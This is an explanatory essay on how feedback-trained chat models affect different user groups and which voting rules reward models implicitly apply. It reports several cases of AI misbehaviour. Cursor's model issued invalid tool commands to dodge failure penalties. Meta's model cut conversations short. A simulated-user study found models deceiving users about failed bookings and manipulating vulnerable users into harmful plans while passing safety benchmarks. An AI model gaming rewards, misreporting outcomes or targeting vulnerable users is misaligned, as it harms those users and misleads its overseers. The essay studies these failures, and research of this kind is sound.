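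Some users had complained about the flattery, but removing it upset others who wanted to keep it. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which validated users less and which outside experts judged better at handling mental health problems. Some users told the company that it was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that when OpenAI announced it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose the old model every day, and some of them protested.

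### The goblins

Letting users choose a personality may not resolve this conflict, even if only those who want warmth select it. If the company trains the same parameters to perform each personality, the training for one can affect the others. OpenAI found an example in a personality called "Nerdy", whose system prompt instructed the model to be a playful and enthusiastic mentor. During training, a reward signal that favoured answers in this style also favoured metaphors about goblins and gremlins.

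This case shows how a learned change can appear outside its scope, meaning the users, tasks and settings where it is supposed to take effect. This is called leakage, and companies rarely publish measurements of it. The reward came from OpenAI's own training and not from users' votes, so the case does not show one person's rating affecting another, but a thumbs up for one personality could leak in the same way.

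OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to at least November 2025. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and that of "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem alarming at the time. A larger increase followed with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at which users were seeing the words. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as common per response under Nerdy as elsewhere. A third of the mentions were in replies to people who were not using that personality.

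The playful prompt could have caused the concentration, so OpenAI compared answers to the same training tasks with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the Nerdy reward tended to score the answers with creatures higher. OpenAI then tracked how often the words appeared during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both conditions, though the reward applied only with the prompt.

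If goblin mentions double everywhere, users who chose Nerdy see far more new ones than anyone else does. But Nerdy's share of the total stays at two-thirds, so one in three of the additional mentions goes to someone who never chose it. Even a small increase for each of these other users can add up, because 97.5% of responses are outside the intended scope.

OpenAI describes a feedback loop with five steps:

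1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive verbal habit.
3. The habit becomes more common in rollouts, the answers that the model generates during training.
4. OpenAI uses some of these rollouts as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The model then produces the habit even more readily.

In the fourth step, an answer about goblins becomes an example for a later model to imitate, so that model can learn the habit without the Nerdy reward. OpenAI found many such examples in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with an unusual number of mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had.

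To fix the problem, OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March 2026, which reduced the mentions of creatures in GPT-5.4. The company also removed the reward that favoured them and filtered training data that contained the words. GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause, so it added an instruction to its coding product, Codex, to suppress the habit there. OpenAI's account gives no figures for a model trained entirely after these repairs, so it does not show how completely they worked.

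Riedl, a researcher interviewed by Northeastern University (2026), warned that companies have little influence over a long training run once it starts and may discover an unwanted behaviour only months later. OpenAI's timeline supports his warning, though finding the cause of the goblin habit took longer than noticing it. The habit was also unusually easy to trace, because mentions of goblins are conspicuous and a computer can count them. If training for one personality had made the model slightly more deferential to everyone, the change would have been harder to trace because there would have been no particular word to search for.

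### What users gained from Meta's training on hearts

Meta's experiment with hearts gives better evidence than either OpenAI case that training on some people's feedback changes what others experience, because it used real votes from users and tested the results on randomly assigned groups. The 28% rise in hearts, from about 1,000 to 1,280 per million responses, has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 19% to 37%. The 9.7% rise for the version that gave hearts less weight has an interval of about 1% to 19%. Han and colleagues calculated these intervals as if every prompt were independent, but one person can send many prompts, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

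In every version, more than 99.8% of responses received no heart. The result shows that more people loved a reply, but not whether the others were indifferent or annoyed.

Among the ten most common uses, hearts rose most in role-playing, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship. Meta's training data already had more hearts from these kinds of conversation. But the model's tone became more cheerful in general, with more exclamation marks, while the length of its answers hardly changed. The reward model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, and the researchers judged it useful only for tone and style. People who came for company seem to have gained the most. It is unknown whether people who wanted information minded getting a tone that others had rewarded.

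The model's premature goodbyes show that some users' feedback can harm others even when their tastes don't differ. The people who gave hearts to farewells presumably did not want their own conversations cut short either. Their feedback harmed others, and perhaps themselves, because training reinforced something other than what they had approved of.

The researchers saw this reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the score is meant to measure, only in the version with the higher weight. But most of the increase in goodbyes had already appeared in the milder version, which they considered a healthy balance and which used "bye" in 2.0% of its responses. They suggest rewarding hearts only when a response also scores well on helpfulness, so that a cheerful goodbye couldn't make up for an unhelpful response.

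Cursor's coding model had a similar mix of gains and hidden problems. In a live test of versions trained on users' reactions, their code stayed in users' projects 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%. Most programmers want code that works, so feedback from one of them probably helps many others. But Jackson and colleagues had originally discarded any training example in which the model issued an invalid command to one of its tools. The model could therefore avoid the penalty for failing by issuing an invalid command, and it began to do so on tasks it was likely to fail. This would mainly hurt users with the hardest tasks, and an average over all users could easily hide it. The team fixed the problem by counting invalid commands as failures.

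### When vulnerable users' ratings teach manipulation

In the live cases, the change affected people in general, but a model can also learn to treat some people badly and the rest well. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using other language models to simulate users. They had these simulated users talk to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training. They labelled especially well-received conversations thumbs up and especially badly received ones thumbs down, trained the model on the labels with KTO, and repeated the process with the updated model.

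The researchers built four settings. In one, users described a temptation, such as taking drugs, and gave good ratings when the model encouraged them. In another, the model tried to book a ticket, but its booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. In the third, users asked for advice on whether to do something harmful for the first time, and in the fourth, they asked political questions. Within a few rounds of training, the model encouraged drug use and violence, falsely reported that bookings had succeeded, and agreed with extreme political views. The same general pattern appeared in larger models, up to 27 billion parameters.

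Not everyone would reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs, so the team made only some of the simulated users in the first setting gameable, meaning that a harmful answer could win their approval. Their background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, while the other users seemed independent and rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while still giving appropriate advice to the other 98%. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the share of gameable users shrank.

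In the earlier example, everyone got answers of the same length, so a large majority would have outweighed two people in a hundred. Here the model could give different answers to different people, so the majority's good ratings did not protect the vulnerable users. A gameable user's thumbs up harmed others like them, including people who might never rate anything. Williams and colleagues point out that paid annotation carries less of this risk, because the model usually has no information about the annotator and can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general.

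Standard tests did not detect the harm. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored the same as the original on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, which did not contain the cues that set off the harmful behaviour. Adding safety data did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up 75% of the training data, but it improved the benchmark scores, so the model looked safer than it was. Using another language model to screen out harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about its failed bookings and started talking users out of travelling.

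It is uncertain how far this applies to real products. Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward harm and tested a mixed population in only one setting. The prompt in that setting described the user's character, which made vulnerable users easier to identify, though the result held when the description did not call them gullible. The researchers did not test real users, partly for ethical reasons, but they argue that the result still matters if even a small minority of real users give this kind of feedback.

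No published experiment appears to have repeated the 2% test with real raters. Later evidence suggests that models adjust how much they agree based on who they seem to be talking to. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a profile of the user immediately before a question designed to elicit undue agreement, inappropriate agreement rose by almost seven percentage points on average. An earlier conversation that revealed a personality also raised it, even when the personality was someone else's, so tailoring to the user doesn't fully explain the effect. The study did not retrain the models on users' votes, so it supports only one step in the process, that models can respond to cues about the user.

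A small group can also influence a model on purpose. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues at MIT, 2025) found that one ordinary user's votes could lastingly change what small open models state as fact. This is one argument for limiting each user's influence.

### The missing measurement

No public study appears to have measured how an update trained on feedback affected the welfare of different groups of real users, including those who gave no ratings. OpenAI published the cause of a failure, and Meta published the average change in heart reactions, but neither reported how many people were worse off or by how much.

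The nearest result is from *RAW* (2026), which estimates, for two groups using the same model, how much a refusal reduces the chance that a user engages with the chatbot again. For one fixed version of GPT-4o, a refusal reduced it by 7.6 percentage points in a general sample of conversations and by 2.9 points in a sample with more risky requests. If an update made the model refuse more often, the two groups would therefore probably react differently, and a single average would not show the difference. But the study did not compare a model before and after an update, and users who come back are not necessarily better off, as GPT-4o's success in live testing showed.

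The theory for such a study exists. Wojtowicz and colleagues compare the impact vector of an ordinarily trained model with that of the model that would maximise total welfare. People whose preferences point from the first vector towards the second lose from ordinary training, and people with the opposite preferences gain. The same comparison between a model before and after an update would show who gained and who lost from it. This requires data on the preferences of people who don't give ratings, and on how the model's choices changed across the conversations people actually have.

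Outsiders lack much of that data. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) note in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that governments and independent researchers need ways to evaluate AI systems under realistic conditions. Public conversations may help show how a model behaves, but finding out whom the behaviour helps or harms also requires information about the users.

Companies could learn more about whom an update harms from the live tests they already run if they reported results separately for different kinds of user and surveyed people who never use the feedback buttons. Even then, each person normally sees only one version of the model, so the test can show that a group did worse on average but not how many people within it were harmed. To find that out, a company would have to let the same people use both versions long enough for the appeal of flattering answers to wear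 off.

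## Which voting rule does ordinary training apply without saying so?

Standard training already contains a rule for settling disagreements between raters. A reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks answers in the same order as a voting rule called the Borda count. An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that this happens even when the designers mean to stay neutral about whose preferences should win.

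An answer's Borda score is the chance that a random rater prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. An answer scores higher when it beats more alternatives, regardless of how strongly raters prefer it.

### Why the reward model follows the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, stated this result for AI training, though the main equation goes back to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on ranking players in tournaments. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. Take a single prompt, and draw both answers in each comparison independently from the same pool. Assume that the company has unlimited comparisons and that the reward model can give each answer y any score r(y). The Bradley–Terry loss is then

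loss = −(average over pairs y, z of P(y beats z) × log σ(r(y) − r(z)))

where P(y beats z) is the share of raters who prefer y to z, and σ is the function from the Bradley–Terry formula. Where the loss is lowest, a tiny change to any one score makes no difference to it, so the derivative with respect to r(y) is zero. This gives, for every answer y,

average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of P(y beats z)

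The left side is the win rate the reward model predicts for y. The right side is y's actual win rate, which is its Borda score (an answer drawn against itself counts as a tie). Training therefore adjusts the reward model's scores until the two win rates match for every answer.

The second step uses monotonicity. Let f(t) be the average over z of σ(t − r(z)). This function is the same for every answer and strictly increases with t. Since the Borda score of each answer y equals f(r(y)), an answer with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward.

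Developers often add a small penalty of strength λ on large scores. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, show that this adds a term λr(y) to the predicted win rate. That term also increases with the score, so the order stays the same.

Training the chat model multiplies each answer's old probability by exp(β × reward), so answers with higher Borda scores get larger boosts. The same holds for DPO under these ideal conditions. The answer with the highest score may still not become the most common, because an answer that the starting model almost never gives can stay rare even after a large boost.

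### How a majority's favourite can lose

Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers in the order a, b, c, and the other 40% rank them b, c, a. If they compare all three pairs equally often, the results are:

| Answer | Preferred to a | Preferred to b | Preferred to c | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| b | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
| c | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

Answer b wins, although 60% of raters prefer a to b. The best-fitting scores put b about 0.31 points ahead of a, so the reward model predicts that 58% of raters prefer b to a, but only 40% do. With β at 10, a chat model that started out giving a and b equally often would end up giving b about 21 times as often. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) has the same example with five people choosing between colours.

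Nobody ranks c first, but including it changes the winner. If the company had collected comparisons only between a and b, a would have won by 60 to 40. Including c helps b more than a, because everyone prefers b to c but only 60% prefer a to c. When the company draws the two answers in each comparison independently, b wins if c makes up more than a fifth of the draws, and a wins if it makes up less. The answers that raters see usually come from a language model, so how often the model produces each answer can determine which group's favorite wins.

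### What changes if the company counts majorities first

Some developers collect several judgements on each pair of answers and keep only the majority's choice, treating the rest as noise. According to Halpern and colleagues, training on these labels produces the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many pairwise contests they win. In the example, a wins two contests, b wins one and c wins none. The company would therefore train its model towards a, however often it sampled c.

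This step removes the size of each majority from the data, though it may look like routine data cleaning. The unanimous preference for b over c now counts the same as the 60% preference for a over b, and the labels no longer show that 40% of raters rank a last.

### Near-duplicate answers

A language model often words the same answer in many ways, which changes how often each kind of answer appears in the pool. Suppose again that a, b and c appear in equal numbers, so b wins. If the model adds three paraphrases of a, and raters split evenly between wordings of the same answer, c falls from a third of the pool to a sixth. That is below the threshold of a fifth, so a wins. Adding three paraphrases of b instead also reduces c to a sixth, so b loses because the model produced more wordings of it.

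Procaccia and colleagues turn this problem into a formal requirement called robustness to approximate clones. If a company adds a near-copy of an existing answer, the two should get almost the same score, and the scores of the other answers should hardly change. They prove that standard training fails this requirement.

Their remedy places all possible answers in a space where similar answers are close together. Each sampled answer gets a weight equal to the share of the space that lies nearer to it than to any other sampled answer. A comparison then counts in proportion to the product of its two answers' weights. The paraphrases of a would share the weight that a had alone, so if a, b and c began with equal weights, b would keep winning. The method satisfies the requirement as long as raters' preferences change smoothly from one answer to its neighbours. In a small test on a single prompt,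 where language models wrote and rated the answers, near-copies changed the standard scores significantly more than the weighted ones.

Someone still has to decide which answers count as similar. Two replies can share nearly all their words and give opposite advice, and a measure that rated them as similar would break the smoothness assumption. Also, c still has influence after weighting, but that influence depends on how much of the space c represents, which is less arbitrary than how often the model produced it.

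### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's ratings but is not an input to the reward model. This most obviously includes the rater's identity, but also the instructions the rater was following, facts that only the rater knows, and passing moods or mistakes.

They illustrate it with an imaginary chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Its makers ask users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which helps students from low-income families pay for their studies. Most users are well off and would rather read something else, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out. Suppose the information lowers utility by one unit for 80% of users and raises it by ten units for the other 20%. Including it would raise average utility by 1.2 units, but 80% of users would prefer to leave it out. The richer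 students rated honestly and gained a little convenience, but the poorer ones may not learn how they could afford college.

The same researchers show why strong needs count for so little. An answer's Borda score equals the average, across raters, of the share of other answers that each rater likes less. The most a rater can do for an answer is rank it first, whether it is slightly better than the next one or changes that person's life. This also limits the influence of a few people with extreme preferences, which a company may welcome, but it gives raters a reason to misreport their rankings.

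Training does rank answers by average utility if the hidden differences between raters spread opinions around each answer's average in the same way for every answer. The grant example doesn't meet this condition, because opinions about the grant vary far more than opinions about, say, essay tips. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. A company that wants to maximise average welfare therefore needs information besides pooled choices.

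The researchers tested the effect on HH-RLHF, in which raters judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. A reward model trained on the whole collection isn't given the standard each rater used. The researchers gave three reward models pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained only on helpfulness scored the harmful response higher 52.4% of the time, compared with 3.7% for the model trained only on harmlessness and 25.1% for the model trained on both. The harmlessness model was no better than chance at picking the more helpful answer, so dropping the helpfulness data would not have solved the problem.

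A company can detect hidden context without knowing its source. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each answer. The range is wide where raters seem to apply different standards. The researchers then calculated how much of the variation in scores came from the answers themselves. In one version of the method, the answers accounted for 89% of the variation in the helpfulness data, 77% in the harmlessness data and only 53% in the two combined. In another version, ranking answers by the low end of their range cut the failure rate on jailbreaks to 13.4%, and accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%.

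### Ranking two answers against every rater's wishes

If everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer always has the higher Borda score. But the proof above assumes that the reward model can give each answer any score. A real reward model computes all its scores with one set of parameters, so changing one score changes others. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) shows that such a model can fail to give an answer the higher score even when everyone prefers it.

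The example below uses a linear reward model, which describes each answer by fixed features and gives each feature a weight. It adapts a four-answer construction from Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*. In the example, 60% of the raters care only about warmth and 40% care only about brevity, and every rater compares every pair of answers.

| Answer | Warmth | Brevity | Learned score |
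|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain, slightly improved | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.003 |
| Long | 1 | −10 | 0.28 |
| Very long and warm | 10 | −20 | 0.51 |

Every rater prefers the improved answer to the plain one because it is both warmer and briefer, yet the model gives it a lower score. The majority prefers the two long answers because they are warmer. A linear model could score them highly by rewarding warmth, but the very long answer has ten times the warmth of the long one, and the votes don't support so large a gap in scores. Penalising brevity fits the votes better because it raises both long answers by suitable amounts. The model then penalises warmth very slightly to correct the remaining error. The plain and improved answers differ so little that ranking them wrongly adds almost nothing to the loss.

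Hollender and Kraiczy compare this to a limited budget. When raters disagree, training penalises large gaps between scores because some raters will always prefer the lower-scored answer, so the weights have to stay small. Training uses this budget on the comparisons that are most common or that involve the largest differences in features. They proved that unanimity can still fail if the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a simple neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two units. For linear rewards, they restored unanimity in an idealised setting where the comparisons cover every direction in feature space evenly and all involve differences of the same size. Companies might therefore reduce the problem by choosing more carefully which answers to compare.

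Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, measured such failures on real preferences. In their data, groups of five people had each ranked four statements written by a language model. A linear reward model fitted with the Bradley–Terry loss to 500 of these rankings reversed 2.24% of the unanimous preferences and 22.71% of the other majority preferences. A method that directly penalises reversals reduced these rates to 0.44% and 1.72% with the same features, so most of the errors came from how the model was fitted, not from features too crude to express what people wanted. Commercial reward models usually learn their features as well as their weights, so their error rates could be quite different.

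More detailed features don't remove the underlying conflict. Suppose two-thirds of raters prefer a to b, two-thirds prefer b to c, and two-thirds prefer c to a, which can happen even if each rater is consistent. To match these votes, the gaps between scores would have to add up to 2.08 points around the cycle, but for any real set of scores they add up to zero. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) divides a reward model's avoidable error into two parts, one caused by failing to tell answers apart and the other by contradictions like this one. Finer features reduce the first part but tend to increase the second, because they expose more cycles. In the paper's experiments, the total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

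### How much welfare ordinary training can lose

Comparisons record which answer people prefer but not how much they care. Distortion measures how much welfare a voting rule can lose because this information is missing. It is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average welfare to the average welfare the rule delivers. A rule with a distortion of 5 delivers, for some population, only a fifth of what was possible.

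Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, analyzed the standard training methods. They give each person a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer, and assume that the person chooses A over B with probability σ(η × (utility of A − utility of B)). A higher η means that choices follow utilities more reliably. With η at 10, someone who values A at 0.1 more than B chooses A 73% of the time, and someone who values A at 1 more chooses it almost always. The second person's preference is ten times as strong but moves the expected vote only about twice as far from an even split.

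This flattening can hide a much better answer. Suppose 4.8% of people value answer a at 1 and every other answer at 0, while everyone else values a at 0 and every other answer at 0.01. With η at 10, raters split almost exactly 50–50 on every pair of answers. Yet answer a gives an average welfare of 0.048, about five times the 0.0095 that any other answer gives. If each rater gives only one comparison, the data look like coin flips and no rule can pick out a.

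The main bounds are:

| Situation | Distortion |
|---|---|
| Any rule, one comparison per rater | At least (η/2) × (1 + e^−η)/(1 − e^−η) |
| Standard training, no limit on drift from the starting model | At least about η when η is large, and at most η × (1 + e^−η)/(1 − e^−η) |
| Standard training with a limit on drift | Can grow exponentially with η |
| The same, if the company chooses the two answers in a pair jointly | Can be unlimited, whatever η is |

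*Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) gives the upper bound in the second row, which applies when raters compare all answers equally often. This bound improves on one by Gölz and colleagues that grew with the square of η. At η = 10, standard training can lose a factor of about 10, and no rule can guarantee losing less than a factor of 5. Nash learning, which trains on the pairwise preferences without first reducing them to scores, achieves the factor of 5. Alipour and Goyal found nearly the same bounds for Copeland as for Borda, so taking majority votes first does not improve the worst case.

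The limit on drift can make things much worse. Gölz and colleagues consider three answers, a, b and c. Nearly all the comparisons include c, but the starting model almost never gives it. The scores of a and b therefore depend almost entirely on how each does against c. With η at 10, suppose two people in 10,000 value only b, while everyone else values c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0. The minority's votes for b over c are enough to give b a higher score than a. The limit on drift keeps the model from moving to c, so it moves to b, which gives about a five-hundredth of the average welfare that a would.

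The example is extreme because it requires a and b to each make up less than about one in 20,000 of the sampled answers. It also requires the compared answers to differ greatly from what the model would write. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the loss can get when the compared answers match the model's own, beyond the factor of about η that can arise without any limit on drift. All these figures are for the worst possible population, so they don't estimate what users of a real product lose.

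### Broad acceptability, and when the rule makes no difference

Borda's choice can be a good one for a model that everyone has to share. Halpern and colleagues describe the rule as favouring widely acceptable answers over answers with a narrower majority behind them. In the 60/40 example, b is everyone's first or second choice, while a is the last choice of 40% of raters. More people lose out when b is chosen, but each of them loses less. If people value their first choice at 1 and their last at 0, b gives higher average welfare than a whenever the majority values its second choice at more than 1/3.

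The usual objection is that the rule favours bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike. Whether an answer counts as acceptable also depends on the other answers in the pool, and b wins only because c is there. In the grant example, the most widely acceptable reply leaves out what a minority badly needs.

Borda and majority vote produce the same ranking if the win rates fit the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, because both then follow the same underlying scores. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that if we assume only that the majority preferences contain no cycles, some answer still beats every other by majority vote. Borda doesn't always choose that answer. The two rules disagree in the 60/40 example, which contains no cycle.

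A large enough majority does guarantee it. If the first group in that example made up more than two-thirds of raters, answer a would win under Borda as well as Copeland. In general, with m answers sampled equally often, an answer wins under both rules if more than (m − 1)/m of raters rank it first. This threshold is 90% for ten answers and 99% for a hundred. It covers the least favourable case, in which everyone agrees on the same runner-up, and smaller majorities are often enough.

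Nasipuri and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations. When raters' rankings differed more, the Bradley–Terry model reversed more majority and unanimous preferences and fell further behind the method that penalises reversals. A company can probably ignore the choice of rule when raters are checking a date or a calculation, since nearly all of them should prefer the correct answer. They are much less likely to agree that strongly on tone, politics or how much to say about a grant.

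## Which other aggregation rules are available, and what does each protect?

When raters disagree, the rule for combining their preferences determines who gets the answers they want. A company can keep the Borda count that ordinary training implicitly uses, or choose a rule that favours the average user, the worst-off group, or the majority, or one that gives each group influence in proportion to its size. It can't have all of these at once, and Arrow's impossibility theorem, published in 1951, is part of the reason.

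### Why no rule has every desirable property

The economist Kenneth Arrow considered any procedure that takes people's rankings of three or more options, whatever those rankings are, and returns one collective ranking. He set three conditions:

- **Unanimity:** if everyone prefers a to b, then a ranks above b.
- **Independence:** whether a ranks above b depends only on how people rank those two, and not on what they think of c.
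- **No dictator:** no single person's preferences always prevail.

Arrow proved that no procedure meets all three. One proof uses decisive groups, where an answer that all members prefer always ranks above the alternative. Unanimity makes the whole population decisive. Suppose a decisive group is split into two parts. The first part ranks three answers a, b, c, the second ranks them b, c, a, and everyone outside the group ranks them c, a, b. Both parts prefer b to c, so b ranks above c. If a also ranks above c, the first part has overruled everyone else on that pair. If it doesn't, then b must rank above a, and the second part has overruled everyone else. Independence means that the same part would win that pair however people ranked the remaining answer, and a short further argument extends the win to every pair, so one of the parts is decisive by itself. Repeating the split eventually leaves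 a decisive group of one person, who is a dictator.

A reward model is a procedure of this kind because its scores rank the answers. Ordinary training does not satisfy independence, so an answer that nobody ranked first could change which of two others wins.

Arrow's theorem doesn't apply if the procedure can use chance. A company could draw one rater at random for each prompt and follow that person's ranking. The chance that a ranks above b would then depend only on how people rank those two, and nobody would always prevail. But a model that uses chance can answer the same question differently each time. The theorem also doesn't apply if people report how much they value each option. Adding up those values meets all three conditions, provided one person's units mean the same as another's, but ordinary comparisons don't directly record how much people value anything.

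Arrow took the options as fixed, whereas a reward model's features determine which answers it can tell apart. Dong and colleagues proved a tradeoff between the two kinds of error that result. Let the excess loss be how much worse a reward model predicts the votes than a perfect predictor would. For reward models whose predictions are no more lopsided than the votes,

excess loss ≥ 2e + ½ℓ²C

e is the mean squared error from treating different answers as the same. C is the chance that three randomly drawn answers form a majority cycle in which every majority exceeds 50% by at least δ, multiplied by a weight of at most ¼. ℓ is log((1 + 2δ)/(1 − 2δ)). As the features get finer, e can only fall, but the paper's guaranteed minimum for C can only rise. A similar result holds for DPO. Training the features and the scores together doesn't reliably find the best balance.

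In the earlier cycle of three answers, a, b and c, each step has a two-thirds majority. A reward model whose features distinguish all three has the lowest total error when it scores them equally, so it predicts 50% where the votes are 67%. A reward model whose features don't distinguish a from c also does best with equal scores, and its total error is the same. More generally, a reward model can give finer features no weight, so with unlimited data and a perfect fit they can't increase its total error. Where total error rose with finer features in Dong and colleagues' experiments, imperfect fitting is the likely reason. But better features can't remove a cycle, so a company still needs a rule for handling one.

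### Average welfare and what raters must reveal

Average welfare is the mean utility that users get from an answer. In the Pell Grant example, a chatbot that maximised it would include the grant information, because a gain of ten units for a fifth of students outweighs a loss of one unit for the rest. Under this rule, a small group gets the answer it prefers when its members' gains add up to more than everyone else's losses, but it can lose every time if they never do.

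Pooled comparisons can't always show which answer has the highest average utility, but *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) shows that, under stronger assumptions, one comparison from each of enough raters identifies an answer with close to the highest average utility. The paper describes each rater by a vector of weights on an answer's features and scales every vector to a length of one. It also assumes that the company can find a pair of answers that differ in any chosen direction in feature space.

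Suppose we give each rater a pair that differs in a random direction and record which way the rater chose. Over many random pairs, one person's recorded directions would average to an arrow pointing the same way as that person's preference vector. The average over many people who each answer one question therefore points along the population's average preference. Each person's arrow has the same length, so someone who cares mildly about everything gets the same total weight as someone who cares deeply. The method captures how much the grant matters to a student compared with that student's other concerns, but not compared with other students' concerns.

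Even under these assumptions, one comparison per rater can't show how widely utilities vary around the average. If raters choose the warmer of two answers half the time, they may all be indifferent, or half may strongly want warmth while the other half strongly want the opposite. Asking each rater twice, on different prompts, separates the two cases, because indifferent raters contradict themselves half the time and raters with strong views almost never do. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per rater are enough to identify the full distribution of preferences, as is a single graded comparison, in which raters respond only if they strongly prefer one answer. To use two comparisons, the company has to record that they came from the same person, and preference datasets usually don't include this information.

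Asking raters to choose the best of three answers adds similar information. Suppose half of raters rank three answers a, b, c and the other half rank them c, b, a. Every pairwise vote is a tie, as it would be if all six possible rankings were equally common. But when raters choose the best of the three, nobody picks b in the first case, while a third of raters do in the second. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that, under suitable conditions, choices among three reveal essentially the whole distribution. The time a rater takes to decide can also indicate how strongly they feel.

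Richer data helps only if the aggregation rule uses it. Gölz and colleagues show that their lower limit on distortion, the worst-case loss of average welfare, still applies to the Borda count when each rater gives several comparisons. To benefit from asking each rater for a second comparison, a company would therefore also have to change how it trains the model.

### The worst-off group

A model can achieve high average welfare and still serve one group badly. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, propose training the model for whichever group it serves worst:

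maximise the lowest value, across groups, of (the group's average reward − the penalty for drift)

The company needs a reward model for each group but doesn't need to know in advance which group each rater belongs to. The method infers the groups from the ratings by expectation–maximisation, which alternates between estimating each rater's group and refitting each group's reward model.

Chakraborty and colleagues prove that training on a single reward model leaves a gap between what a group gets and the best it could get. The minimum gap is larger for groups that have more distinctive preferences or make up a smaller share of raters. They demonstrated this on GPT-2, an early language model, by constructing a majority that wanted positive film reviews of any length and a minority that wanted short reviews of any tone. Ordinary training produced very positive text that didn't reflect the minority's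 preference for brevity. They report that max–min training outperformed existing methods on GPT-2 and on a larger model, Tulu2-7B.

The max–min rule ignores how much everyone else loses. Suppose 99 users want an answer length of 0.5 and one wants 0, with squared losses as in the earlier example. Average welfare is highest at 0.495, but max–min sets the length to 0.25 if the lone user counts as a group. That user's loss falls by 0.18, while the other users' total loss rises by about 6.2. The max–min result depends on how finely the company divides its users, because a group of one has as much influence under this rule as a group of a million.

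Comparing groups also requires a common zero point. Ratings show only differences between scores, so adding a constant to all of one group's rewards leaves its predicted choices unchanged but can change which group appears worst off. A company could measure each group's welfare relative to the starting model, but choosing a different baseline might change which group is protected.

### Nash welfare

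Nash welfare is a compromise between raising average utility and protecting the worst-off. It multiplies people's utilities together, or equivalently averages their logarithms, so a gain counts for more when a person has less. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with an answer worth 3 to half of people and 1 to the other half. Both answers have an average utility of 2. The average logarithm is 0.69 for the first answer and 0.55 for the second, so the first has higher Nash welfare.

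Doubling one person's utilities doesn't change which answer Nash welfare favors, because it adds the same amount to that person's logarithm for every answer. But moving the zero point can change the choice. Suppose every student in the Pell Grant example has a utility of 5 without the grant information. Including it leaves four-fifths of students with 4 and one-fifth with 15, which raises the average logarithm from 1.61 to 1.65, so the chatbot includes it. If every student starts from 2 instead, the same gains and losses leave them with 1 and 12. The average logarithm falls from 0.69 to 0.50, and the chatbot leaves the grant out.

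Nash welfare requires every utility to be positive, and one comparison per rater doesn't provide enough information to calculate it. With richer ratings, the company could use Ge and colleagues' method to approximate it from summary statistics of the preference distribution.

### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

With only ordinary comparisons, a company can still use a rule that handles cycles without breaking them arbitrarily. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities for giving each answer, chosen so that no alternative would beat the mix on average. Write M(y, z) for the share of raters who prefer y to z minus the share who prefer z to y. The condition is that, for every alternative z,

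average of M(y, z) ≥ 0, where y is drawn from the lottery

Suppose 60% of raters prefer a to b, 60% prefer b to c, and 70% prefer c to a. A model that always gives a loses to one that always gives c, which loses to one that always gives b, which loses to the first, so no single answer can meet the condition. The maximal lottery gives a 25% of the time, b 50% and c 25%. Compared with always giving a, it gives b half the time and loses by 20 points, and it gives c a quarter of the time and wins by 40 points, so the two tie overall. It also ties with always giving b and with always giving c. The Borda count would pick c, which has the largest win.

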